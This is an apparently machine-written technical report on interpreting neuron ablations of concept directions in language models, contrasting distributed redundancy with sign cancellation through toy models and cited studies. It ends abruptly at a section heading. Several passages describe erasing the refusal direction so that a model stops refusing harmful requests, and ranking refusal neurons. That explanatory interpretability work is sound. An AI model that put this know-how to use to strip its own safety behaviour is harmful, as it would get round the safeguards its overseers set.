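# Distributed redundancy and sign cancellation: how to interpret neuron ablations of a concept direction in a language model

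## How neurons build a concept direction, and what a failed ablation leaves unexplained

In an ablation, a researcher switches off part of a trained neural network and observes how the network's output changes. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a network does by the computations inside it. This report covers ablations in large language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts have a direction in the space of those lists, and the activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present. Researchers have reported concept directions for truth, humour, sentiment and topic, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) added one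 for the refusal of harmful requests.

To find which neurons produce a concept direction, a researcher can switch off all the neurons that seem most responsible at once and see whether the behaviour goes away. Often it does not. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) measured the accuracy of a linear classifier that detects machine-written text from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Setting the selected neurons to their average values lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators. Doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 0.00 to 0.06 points. The selected neurons had a clear effect only for the sixth generator, where accuracy fell by 1.06 points.

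Either distributed redundancy or sign cancellation could explain a null result of this kind. Under distributed redundancy, more neurons carry the concept than the behaviour needs, so the remaining ones are enough. Under sign cancellation, the selected neurons pushed the activations in opposite directions by nearly equal total amounts, so removing them all together had little effect on the activations. The BERT result fits both explanations. Later layers cannot have made up for the loss, because the classifier was applied directly to the edited activations and no part of BERT recomputed anything after the edit. It is also possible that the selected neurons had little weight in the classifier.

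### The residual stream and the neuron

Nearly all language models today are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Through the whole stack runs the residual stream, one vector per token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each token. Every block then takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream, after earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, as a communication channel that all the blocks share. An activation h at some depth is therefore a plain sum:

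h = embedding + attention outputs so far + MLP outputs so far

Each block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a later block can undo an earlier one's contribution only by adding a vector that points the other way. This is one reason to expect opposing contributions.

The output of an MLP block can be split further, into the contributions of its neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes this split for an ordinary block. Each neuron has a row of input weights, w_in, and a column of output weights, w_out. A fixed nonlinear function turns the dot product of w_in and the normalised stream into a single number, the neuron's activation a. The neuron then adds a·w_out to the stream. The input weights therefore determine when a neuron is active, and the output weights determine the direction in which each unit of activation pushes the stream. A model the size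 of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers. The five models in Li and Subramani's main experiments, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each.

Because many neurons add to the same vector, there is no reason for a concept to belong to just one of them. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) treats an MLP block's output as a combination of features, each formed by a particular group of neurons that are active together.

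### Two ways to find the direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. The researcher collects texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, averages the activations over each set, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless training instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. They then tested the candidate vectors on separate prompts and kept the one that was best at stopping refusals when erased and causing them when added. They had therefore shown that their direction affected behaviour before they considered any neurons, whereas many concept directions have no such demonstrated effect.

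The other method is to train a linear probe, a classifier (often logistic regression) that learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weight vector, again scaled to length one, is the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two sets, whereas the probe uses every example and may find a direction that separates the sets better.

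The difference of means and the direction a probe learns can differ. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, and the concept adds 1 to the first while some unrelated property of the text adds the same random amount to both. The averages with and without the concept then differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A probe does better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the unrelated property, so its direction ends up close to (1, −1) divided by √2. A neuron that writes only to the second coordinate contributes nothing along the difference of means but looks important along the probe direction, even though the concept doesn't change the second coordinate.

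*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) follows Haufe and colleagues in distinguishing a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, from a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places the filter and the pattern at opposite ends of one family, given up to scale by (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. When λ is near zero, this is the classical discriminant, which corrects for every direction in which the activations vary for other reasons. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ.

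In real models, the two methods can produce very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for directions that track whether a model follows the user or the system prompt when the two conflict. The difference of means and a logistic probe both separated the cases cleanly, but the absolute cosine between their directions averaged only 0.069 across layers, where 0 means perpendicular. The methods also differ in how reproducible their directions are. For one small model on English text, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated each direction from separate halves of the data and found an agreement of 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe. On Yoruba text, both values were close to zero (0.105 and −0.016), so neither method found a stable direction there. The study did not repeat the comparison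 at layers chosen to suit the probe, so its results may favor the difference of means.

The difference of means is the more common choice for work on neurons. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) prefers it because earlier work found it more causally involved in model outputs. But neither method proves by itself that the model uses what the direction tracks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare a successful probe to someone who recovers a word from the ripples that block letters leave on a pond. The ripples contain the information, but nothing in the pond uses it. Researchers therefore intervene on the model to test whether it uses the information a probe finds.

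### What one neuron adds to the projection

Let v be a concept direction of length one. The projection s = v·h is the amount of the activation h that lies along it. Because h is a sum, the dot product can go inside:

s = v·(embedding) + v·(attention outputs) + Σ v·(a_i w_out,i)

The last sum runs over all neurons in the layers up to the point where the researcher reads h. The activation a_i is a single number, so it comes out in front, and with c_i = v·w_out,i the formula becomes

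s = Σ c_i a_i + terms from attention and embeddings

Neuron i's contribution is the product c_i a_i, where c_i is fixed after training and a_i changes with every token. If the model has output biases, they add constants to the total. A few architectures also rescale a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and c_i must then include the scale factor.

Several groups use this accounting with a different vector in place of v. Oskin uses the direction that raises the score of the token the model is about to predict, so the contributions of neurons and attention channels sum exactly to what they add to that score. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the MLP block's own total output at that token, so a positive term supports the update and a negative term opposes or cancels part of it.

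The sign of a contribution depends on both factors, and here the kind of neuron matters. In older models such as GPT-2 the activation function is GELU, which returns large positive numbers for strong inputs and never falls much below zero. There the sign of c_i nearly settles the matter. Most recent open models, among them Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Gemma, have gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. In the SwiGLU version, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set it out, the activation is

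a = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x)

where x is the normalised stream and Swish is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Nothing restrains the second factor. If w_gate·x is 3 and w_in·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. Give that neuron a c_i of −0.5 and its contribution is about +2.9: a neuron with "negative" output weights has pushed the projection up.

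Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out in a gated neuron leaves its behavior unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product. The flip does, however, reverse the sign of c_i. Two models that give the same output on every input can therefore have opposite signs of c_i for any gated neuron, so the sign alone gives no information about what the neuron does.

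Oskin found that 48 percent of the components that carried a prediction in Llama-3.2-1B had negative activations, as did 47 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and none in GPT-2. He then used each component's output weights to predict which tokens would gain if he amplified that component. For components with negative activations, the predictions were right 4 percent of the time in the Llama model and 11 percent in the Qwen model. When he included the sign of the activation, accuracy over all components was 96 percent in the Llama model and 97 percent in the Qwen model.

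Some published methods still infer the direction of a neuron's push from the weights. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) run a prompt and a slightly garbled copy of it through the model and score each neuron by c_i times the change in a_i, which is the right product. But they interpret a positive c_i as a push toward refusal and a negative one as a push toward compliance, which is wrong in gated models whenever the activation is negative. Their ranking doesn't correct this. The algorithm as printed takes a root mean square over prompts, which discards the sign, so a list of the top fifty neurons may well include neurons that push in opposite directions.

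The formula is exact for a model that runs undisturbed, but it doesn't give the effect of removing components. When Oskin removed the top contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's score fell by only 42 to 50 percent of their summed contributions, because the remaining components computed something different in the altered stream.

### Switching off neurons, and switching off a direction

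To ablate a neuron, a researcher has to put some number where its activation was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual options. Zero ablation writes 0. Mean ablation writes the neuron's average over a dataset; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation writes the value that the neuron took on some other input. If r_i is the replacement, the immediate change in the projection from ablating a set G of neurons in one layer is

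Δs = Σ c_i (r_i − a_i), summed over the neurons in G

If the neurons are set to zero, this is minus the sum of the contributions in G. If they are set to their means, it depends on how far each neuron was from its average, so a neuron with a large but constant contribution adds nothing. The choice can alter a result. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations lie near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2.

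When G has more than one member, this is a group ablation, and the signs of the terms in the sum matter. Li and Subramani ran large group ablations on six tasks. For each task, they scored every neuron on 1,000 prompts, kept those that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts, and set them all to zero at once. For comparison, they zeroed an equally large random set from the rest of the model. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy loss from zeroing the selected neurons, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. It was clearly positive for four of the tasks. On a Boolean logic task, and on one where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, zeroing the selected neurons did little more damage than zeroing the random ones. The random set controls for the general harm of losing that many neurons, but the comparison doesn't show whether the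 selected neurons had substitutes or offset one another.

A direction ablation takes a different route. It leaves every neuron running and removes from the activation whatever lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

After this step the projection is exactly zero, no matter which neurons, attention heads or embeddings produced it. Arditi and colleagues apply the step at every layer and token position, and show that this is equivalent to editing every matrix that writes to the stream so that none can write along v.

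Group ablation zeroes a set of neurons, which deletes each neuron's entire output vector, including the part unrelated to v, but leaves everything that other neurons wrote along v. Direction ablation removes what all the neurons wrote along v and leaves the rest of their output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats this difference formally. It shows that fixing chosen variables to constants cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and it introduces a broader class of interventions that can, by transforming the old values instead of discarding them. A successful direction ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the projection onto v, but not how individual neurons contribute to that projection.

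### Necessary and sufficient

An ablation tests whether a set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour. Researchers usually test whether the set is sufficient by activation patching, in which they copy activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not. Liu and colleagues use both methods to study refusal. They zero the chosen neurons on harmful prompts to test necessity, and they copy the same neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one to test whether they are sufficient to produce a refusal.

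Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the result of ablating a component does not determine the result of restoring it. If component C is active whenever A or B is active, ablating either one alone has no effect on C, because the other keeps it active. Yet restoring either one in a broken run is enough to reactivate C. If C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one repairs nothing.

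*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified single-block model. The effect of a patch depends on how much a component differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on what the component supplies on one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other. If several components each differ enough to flip the outcome, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them may do nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a patch that changes behaviour identifies one sufficient way to change it, and that other ways may work equally well.

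A failed group ablation supports only the claim that these neurons were not necessary for the measured behaviour on the prompts tested. Redundancy, as in the OR gate, could explain this, but neurons can be unnecessary without having a backup.

### Two models with the same null result

Two imaginary models, R and C, each have fourteen neurons in one layer that write along v, and attention and embeddings contribute nothing to the projection s. Both models have the readout y = min(s, 10), so the behaviour measure y rises with s until s reaches 10 and then stays flat. Real behaviour measures often flatten this way, as a refusal rate must at 100 percent.

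In Model R, each of the 14 neurons contributes +1, so the projection is 14, and y is 10. In Model C, four neurons contribute +6, +5, −6 and −5, and the other ten contribute +1 each. The four large contributions sum to zero, so the projection is 10, and y is again 10.

A researcher who cannot see any of this ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their contributions and sets the top four to zero. In R, all fourteen contributions have the same absolute size, so the researcher can pick any four.

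| | Model R | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | fourteen of +1 | +6, +5, −6, −5 and ten of +1 |
| Sum of absolute contributions | 14 | 32 |
| Projection s | 14 | 10 |
| Cancellation ratio | 1 | 3.2 |
| Behaviour y | 10 | 10 |
| s with the top four removed | 10 | 10 |
| y with the top four removed | 10 | 10 |

The behaviour measure is 10 before and after the ablation in both models. In R, the ablation removed 4 units of projection, exactly the amount the model had beyond what the behaviour required. C had no such surplus, but its projection didn't change because the ablated neurons' contributions summed to zero (6 + 5 − 6 − 5 = 0).

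The cancellation ratio measures this difference by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute value of their sum. For R, this is 14/14 = 1, the lowest possible value, which occurs only when all contributions have the same sign. For C, it is 32/10 = 3.2. The ratio depends on which neurons are included. For the four ablated neurons alone, it is still 1 in R, but in C it is 22/0, which is undefined. A high ratio for a whole model therefore means that some groups of neurons may cancel, but checking a particular group requires a separate calculation.

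R's null result depends on the readout's ceiling at 10. If the readout were y = s, the same ablation would have lowered y from 14 to 10, and the researcher would have reported an effect. In C, the ablation left s unchanged, so any readout that depends only on s would give a null result.

Both models are plausible, and a real network may resemble both. In the twelve-layer model that Oskin trained for most of his measurements, the contributions opposing a prediction totaled a median of twenty times the net contribution, a cancellation ratio of about 41. He also searched this model for small sets of components that could produce a given prediction on their own, starting the search from two different places. In a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets shared no components. The direction he studied was a token's score instead of a concept, and the components included attention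 channels as well as neurons, so the figures do not carry over directly to a concept direction, but they make it unsafe to assume that a network is all R or all C.

Measuring y alone can't distinguish the two models. In this toy example, the projection s can, because it drops in R and stays the same in C. In a real language model, s is harder to interpret. Attention and embeddings also contribute to it, later neurons respond to the altered residual stream, and ablating a group that never wrote along v would leave s unchanged even without cancellation. Telling R from C there requires a further measurement.

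## The case for distributed redundancy

Model R keeps working after it loses four neurons because it has fourteen and needs only ten. Distributed redundancy is the claim that real language models often resemble Model R. But researchers use "redundancy" for at least four arrangements, and in only two of them should removing a few units have no effect.

Copies are units that compute the same thing and write it to the residual stream together. The fourteen neurons of Model R are copies. Four of them are spare only because R's readout stops rising at 10. After four have been ablated, ablating each additional neuron lowers y by 1.

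A backup unit contributes little until another unit is removed. Suppose neuron A contributes +10 and neuron B contributes 0, but B responds to A's output and contributes +10 whenever A is off. Removing either neuron alone leaves y at 10, and removing both takes y to 0. Backup units are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a model offset an ablation.

A concept can also depend on many small contributions, all of which are needed. If a hundred neurons contribute +0.1 each, s is exactly 10, and removing four of them lowers y to 9.6. A noisy experiment can easily miss a drop of 4 percent, so the result may look null even though no other neuron compensated for the missing ones. This is not distributed redundancy as defined here, because the behaviour needs all hundred neurons.

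In a distributed code, the model represents a concept with a pattern across many units, and no single unit reproduces that pattern. Each unit also takes part in other patterns, so its activation is a poor guide to the concept. Removing one unit distorts the pattern a little. The hundred small contributors above are different because the activation of each one rises and falls with the concept, so each weakly signals the concept by itself.

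| Arrangement | A few units removed | Nearly all units removed | Does one unit track the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, more than the behaviour needs | No change | Behaviour fails | Yes |
| Backup units | No change, unless a unit and its backup go together | Behaviour fails | Yes, but a backup does so only after a failure |
| Many small contributions | Small loss, in proportion to the number removed | Behaviour fails | Weakly |
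| Distributed code | Small loss | Behaviour fails | No |

Dalvi and colleagues reported in 2020 that a large share of the neurons in pretrained models such as BERT are redundant, and a 2021 survey of research on individual neurons discussed the finding. Their evidence came largely from similarities between neurons and from classifiers that needed only a small fraction of them. If a classifier outside the network needs only a few neurons, the others hold duplicate information. Ablation can test whether the network itself would behave the same without those others.

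### Copies in early layers, a distributed code in late ones

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, set out to tell copies from a distributed code. He trained small transformers whose MLP units have a fixed logical form. Each unit computes two numbers from the residual stream x,

A = σ(w_a·x) and B = σ(w_b·x)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An intersection unit has the activation A·B. This is high only when both numbers are high, so the unit acts as a soft version of "A and B". Other units compute A·(1 − B), or "A and not B". Like an ordinary neuron, each unit then adds its activation times its output weights to the stream. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, each unit also blends in some ordinary GELU activation, in a proportion that the model learns.

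Setting any single intersection unit to zero hardly changed the loss, with a median change of about zero. Setting all of them to zero, in all twelve layers, raised the loss by 0.65 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). This increase means that the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct next token roughly halved.

Sign cancellation within the ablated set cannot explain the single-unit result, because the set contains only one unit. In Model C, removing only the neuron that contributes +6 lowers y from 10 to 4. But the single-unit result doesn't establish spare capacity either. The model has thousands of intersection units, so an equal share of 0.65 nats would be far less than a thousandth of a nat per unit. Many small contributions without spare capacity would give the same null result, as would a variant of Model C with many opposing contributions, all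 tiny.

Oskin points out that single-unit ablation can't distinguish copies from a distributed code, and he therefore added a rank-restoration test. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. For one layer, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on some text and record what the layer's intersection units together add to the residual stream at each token. This gives a matrix with one row per token and 768 columns, the width of the stream.
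2. Set those units to zero, which raises the loss.
3. Add back an approximation of the recorded matrix whose rows span only r directions.
4. Measure how much of the lost performance returns, and repeat with a larger r.

Rank is informative because it distinguishes exact copies from unrelated units. The recorded row for token t is Σ a_i(t)·w_out,i, summed over the units. If a hundred units are exact copies, they share one activation a(t), and the row is a(t) times the sum of their output vectors. Every row is then a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one however many copies there are. If the hundred units have unrelated activations and unrelated output vectors, the rank is a hundred.

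At layer 0, a rank-4 approximation restored 95 percent of the block's effect. About 180 units shared each distinct computation there, and for each computation Oskin found a single unit whose activation correlated with it above 0.9. At layers 9 and 10, restoring the effect took a rank of about 256. Each computation there used 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7. The rank rose steadily from early to late layers, while the number of units per computation fell from 183 to 14.

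The units in the early layers therefore look like copies of one another, and those in the late layers look like a distributed code. Low rank alone would not prove that the early units are copies, because units that are active on different words but write in the same direction also produce a rank-one matrix. The correlations above 0.9 rule out that alternative for layer 0.

In the late layers, the number of directions that matter could be much smaller than 256. At every layer, one dominant pattern accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the block's activations, yet at layer 10 the rank-one approximation restored only 3.7 percent of the loss. If the approximation adds directions in order of variance, as that result suggests, it reaches the low-variance directions that matter only after many high-variance ones that don't, and 256 is the total it must add to include them. The dominant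 pattern also makes activation strength a poor guide for choosing which neurons to ablate. Ablating the most strongly active neurons in such a layer will remove the wrong ones and produce a null result that involves neither redundancy nor cancellation.

The test provides no evidence about sign cancellation, whatever the value of r. It starts from the sum of the units' outputs, and two units that are always active together but have opposite output vectors add nothing to that sum.

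The model also spread some concepts more widely than others. At layer 10, Oskin compared the best single intersection unit with the best linear combination of the whole block as detectors of simple token properties. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. One unit detected line breaks at 1.00, against 0.97 for the whole block on the same held-out text. For digits the scores were 0.97 and 0.94, for punctuation 0.86 and 0.91, and for capitalised words 0.75 and 0.82. A more abstract computation, active at clause and sentence boundaries, involved 21 units, none of which reproduced it alone. On this evidence, ablating a few neurons is more likely to have little effect for a concept like refusal than for one like "this token is a digit".

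The task does not seem to require copies. Oskin trained further models with a penalty on correlations between the units' A and B values. At the strongest setting, the average correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.016, while perplexity and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, stayed level. Changing one concept without the penalty meant editing a group of units that were active together, with a median size of 562, whereas the same edit needed one unit with the penalty. If copies caused the null results from single-unit ablations in the original model, such ablations should do more damage in the penalised model, so comparing the two models would be a good direct test of the redundancy account.

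All of these models have 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each configuration with only one random seed. He argues that ordinary transformers plausibly share the structure, and his measurements could be run on them unchanged. In the purpose-built units, however, the activation A·B is never negative, so the output weights alone largely determine the sign of a contribution. In the gated models that most researchers ablate, any neuron's activation can take either sign, which gives the opposing contributions behind sign cancellation one more way to arise.

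### Directions that matter more than their neurons

Other evidence for redundancy comes from comparing a direction with the units that write it. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a model of the same size in which a quarter of each MLP block consists of logical units and the rest of ordinary GELU neurons. One unit in layer 0 separates function words and punctuation from content words. Its A value is high for frequent tokens such as commas, line breaks and "the", and its B value separates them from tokens such as "Nintendo". Removing the unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, and so did inverting B.

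Oskin then removed the function-versus-content direction from the layer's output, which removes it from every unit's contribution at once. The loss rose 148 times as much as when he removed a random direction of the same length. For the direction belonging to a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. He concludes that training spreads each feature over many carriers, and that researchers who ablate single units will underestimate how much a feature matters.

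The ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/768 of the activation's squared length, so removing it barely raises the loss, and even a large multiple of that increase can be small. Many directions along which activations vary a good deal would raise the loss far more than a random one when removed, whether or not they track a concept. The location of the damage is better evidence that a direction carries the concept Oskin assigns to it. For the boundary direction, the extra loss was 4.2 times as concentrated at sentence boundaries as elsewhere, though for the other direction it was only 1.6 times as concentrated on function words.

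The same model shows a sign of spare capacity across layers. Removing the logical units of layer 0 alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats, and removing those of any single deeper layer raised it little. The single-layer increases add up to about 3.5 nats, but removing the logical units of all twelve layers together raised the loss by 5.16. Layers that can partly replace one another would produce this surplus, because the others could compensate when one layer's units were removed but not when all were. Many small independent contributions would not, at least if their effects on the loss simply added up. However, removing an equal number of random GELU neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so any ablation of that size would do most of the damage.

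The contrast between neurons and directions is sharper in a larger model. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, to rate photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model gave the rating "Red", meaning unsafe, to only 27.0 percent of the 37 buildings that should have received it. Zhou computed a fear direction as the difference of means between frightening and neutral scenes, none of which contained damaged buildings, and separately selected the 256 neurons whose activations best distinguished the frightening scenes. Adding half of that difference to the stream at layers 22 to 24 raised the share of unsafe buildings rated Red to 75.7 percent, and subtracting it removed every Red rating. A random direction of the same length had no significant effect. Zhou also amplified the 256 neurons in one run and set them to zero in another,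 and found that they carried none of the transfer to the building task.

On the emotion task that Zhou used to select the neurons, setting them to zero lowered the share of frightening scenes that the model recognised by 0.129, or nine of 70 images, and left the other emotions almost unchanged. Zeroing comparable sets of other neurons had almost no effect. Redundancy would explain why zeroing the selected neurons makes no difference on the building task if many more neurons write the fear direction and the model can use the rest for that task.

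But the comparison between neurons and direction is uneven. Steering adds a fixed amount to the stream for every input, while scaling a neuron changes the stream only in proportion to the neuron's activation, and neurons that respond to terrified crowds may be inactive on a photograph of a cracked wall. Zhou also selected the 256 neurons using four measures of how they respond to fear and none of the direction they write in. Some may add to the fear direction, some may subtract from it, and others may have no component along it. Only 51 of them are in the three layers where Zhou defined the direction.

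Even a cleaner experiment of this kind would not settle the matter, because redundancy and sign cancellation both predict that ablating a direction can remove a behaviour when ablating its neurons does not. In both Model R and Model C, removing the top four neurons leaves y at 10, while removing the direction v takes both s and y to 0. R loses its behaviour because ablating the direction affects all fourteen copies at once. C loses it because ablating the direction removes the net projection of 10, to which the four large neurons together added nothing. Oskin's result partly escapes this objection because he removed a single unit. Zhou removed 256 together, and that result does not rule out that their contributions offset one another.

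### Six neurons that can replace one another

Evidence from an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B, does separate the two explanations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) estimated which neurons had the most influence on the next token for each of ten million prompts. They linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups called communities. One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14. After the article "an", these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel.

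The six neurons matter as a group. Shilov and colleagues measured their effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Setting the six neurons to zero on prompts that end in "an" changed the next-token distribution by a median of 4.99. Setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers also kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and set every other MLP neuron in those layers to zero. The median divergence was only 0.053, even though the layers have 86,016 neurons in total.

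To find out how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets on 100 prompts where the group had passed both tests. In every run, they kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except for the four general ones.

| Community neurons left on | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The four other than those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
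| The three other than those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

None of the six neurons is necessary while the other five remain, not even the one in layer 14, which produces most of the effect on its own. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to one outcome and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

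Sign cancellation can't account for these numbers. Each single ablation removes only one neuron, so no two removed effects can cancel, and removing all six has a very large effect, so their influences on the prediction don't sum to zero. The numbers also don't fit well with many small contributions and no redundancy. Removing all six raises the divergence by 4.5, or 0.75 per neuron if split equally, but no single removal raises it by more than about 0.01. Part of that gap arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in token scores, which makes small changes look even smaller. But two neurons preserve the prediction almost as well as six, so there is spare capacity on any measure.

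It is less clear whether the six neurons are copies, which all contribute all along, or backups, which increase their output when another is removed. The other neurons in their layers were off, so they could not have compensated, but attention and the remaining layers could still respond. The later neurons in the group could too, because the neuron in layer 14 receives a different input once the one in layer 5 is removed. Recording the activations of the remaining five after each removal would show whether they are copies or backups.

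The result is also narrower than a claim about concept directions. Shilov and colleagues tested the subsets in a network that had already lost tens of thousands of neurons, and only on prompts where they knew the group was important. They measured the output distribution and did not project the six neurons' outputs onto a shared direction, so the signs and sizes of the individual contributions are unknown.

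Not every group in the same model is redundant. In one community of seven neurons, which copies a name from earlier in the prompt, a single neuron in layer 23 is indispensable. Removing it raised the community's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The same method found both this neuron and the six interchangeable ones. Together, all communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, so for most of the model's predictions there is no comparable evidence for or against redundancy.

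### Does a small circuit count against redundancy?

If a model carried each concept on far more neurons than it needs, a tiny fraction of its neurons should not be able to account for a whole behaviour. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found such fractions. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Their behaviour measure m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They ranked neurons by an estimate of each one's effect on m, took the highest-ranked as the circuit, and calculated two quantities:

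faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

"Not intact" means mean-ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the task by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network can't perform the task without it. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values, in a model with more than 450,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

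The completeness score limits the case for redundancy. If the model had a second full set of carriers outside the circuit, agreement would have survived the circuit's removal. Any large reserve of copies or backups for this behaviour therefore has to be among the 200.

The circuit itself may still contain redundant neurons, though, because neither score involves removing one member and keeping the rest. If all fourteen neurons of Model R are treated as the circuit, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, although R can lose any four of them without harm. The six "an" neurons are a real example, since together they pass a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity, yet each is dispensable. A small sufficient set also need not be the only one. Any ten of R's neurons are enough to hold y at 10, so there are 1,001 sufficient sets of ten, each with a faithfulness of 1. The four neurons outside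 each set still produce a y of 4, so its completeness is 0.4 instead of the ideal 0, and that difference is the only sign that the set has substitutes.

The two scores can't detect cancellation either. In Model C, the ten neurons that each contribute +1 form a circuit with perfect scores. Alone they produce a y of 10, and without them y is 0, because the contributions of the four large neurons cancel. The circuit would leave out those four neurons, even though their contributions are the largest in the model by magnitude.

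Subject–verb agreement in short template sentences is also a task for which a small circuit is more likely to suffice. It resembles the digits and line breaks that Oskin found on single units more than the abstract computations that his models spread over dozens of units. A 200-neuron circuit for agreement is therefore weak evidence that refusal or deception would fit into a circuit of similar size.

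## The case for sign cancellation

Some neurons raise the projection (promoters) and others lower it (suppressors). A ranking by absolute size mixes the two, so their effects can cancel when a researcher removes the top-ranked neurons together. In Model C, the researcher removed the four neurons with the largest absolute contributions (+6, +5, −6 and −5), and the projection stayed at 10. A signed ranking would have put +6 and +5 first, and removing only those two neurons would have lowered the projection to −1. A null result from ablating the top of an absolute ranking may therefore come from the selection rule and not from how the model stores the concept.

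Such mixing can arise by chance. Suppose that the selected neurons make contributions of roughly equal size, and that each is independently as likely to be positive as negative. Ablating fifty of them then moves the projection, on average, about as far as ablating five or six neurons that all push the same way. In roughly a quarter of such sets, ablating all fifty moves it less than ablating the first ten. Real contributions differ in size, and a selection method can favour one sign by accident. Still, a researcher who selects neurons without regard to sign should expect a group ablation to have a much smaller effect than the summed sizes of the individual contributions.

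Removing a suppressor can strengthen a behaviour, whereas removing a spare copy can only weaken it or leave it unchanged. Under sign cancellation, some ablations should therefore raise the behaviour measure, and ablating part of a set can have a larger effect than ablating all of it. The increase may not show if the measure has a ceiling. In Model C, removing only the −6 and −5 neurons raises the projection from 10 to 21, but y stays at its ceiling of 10.

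### Fifty neurons that did less than ten

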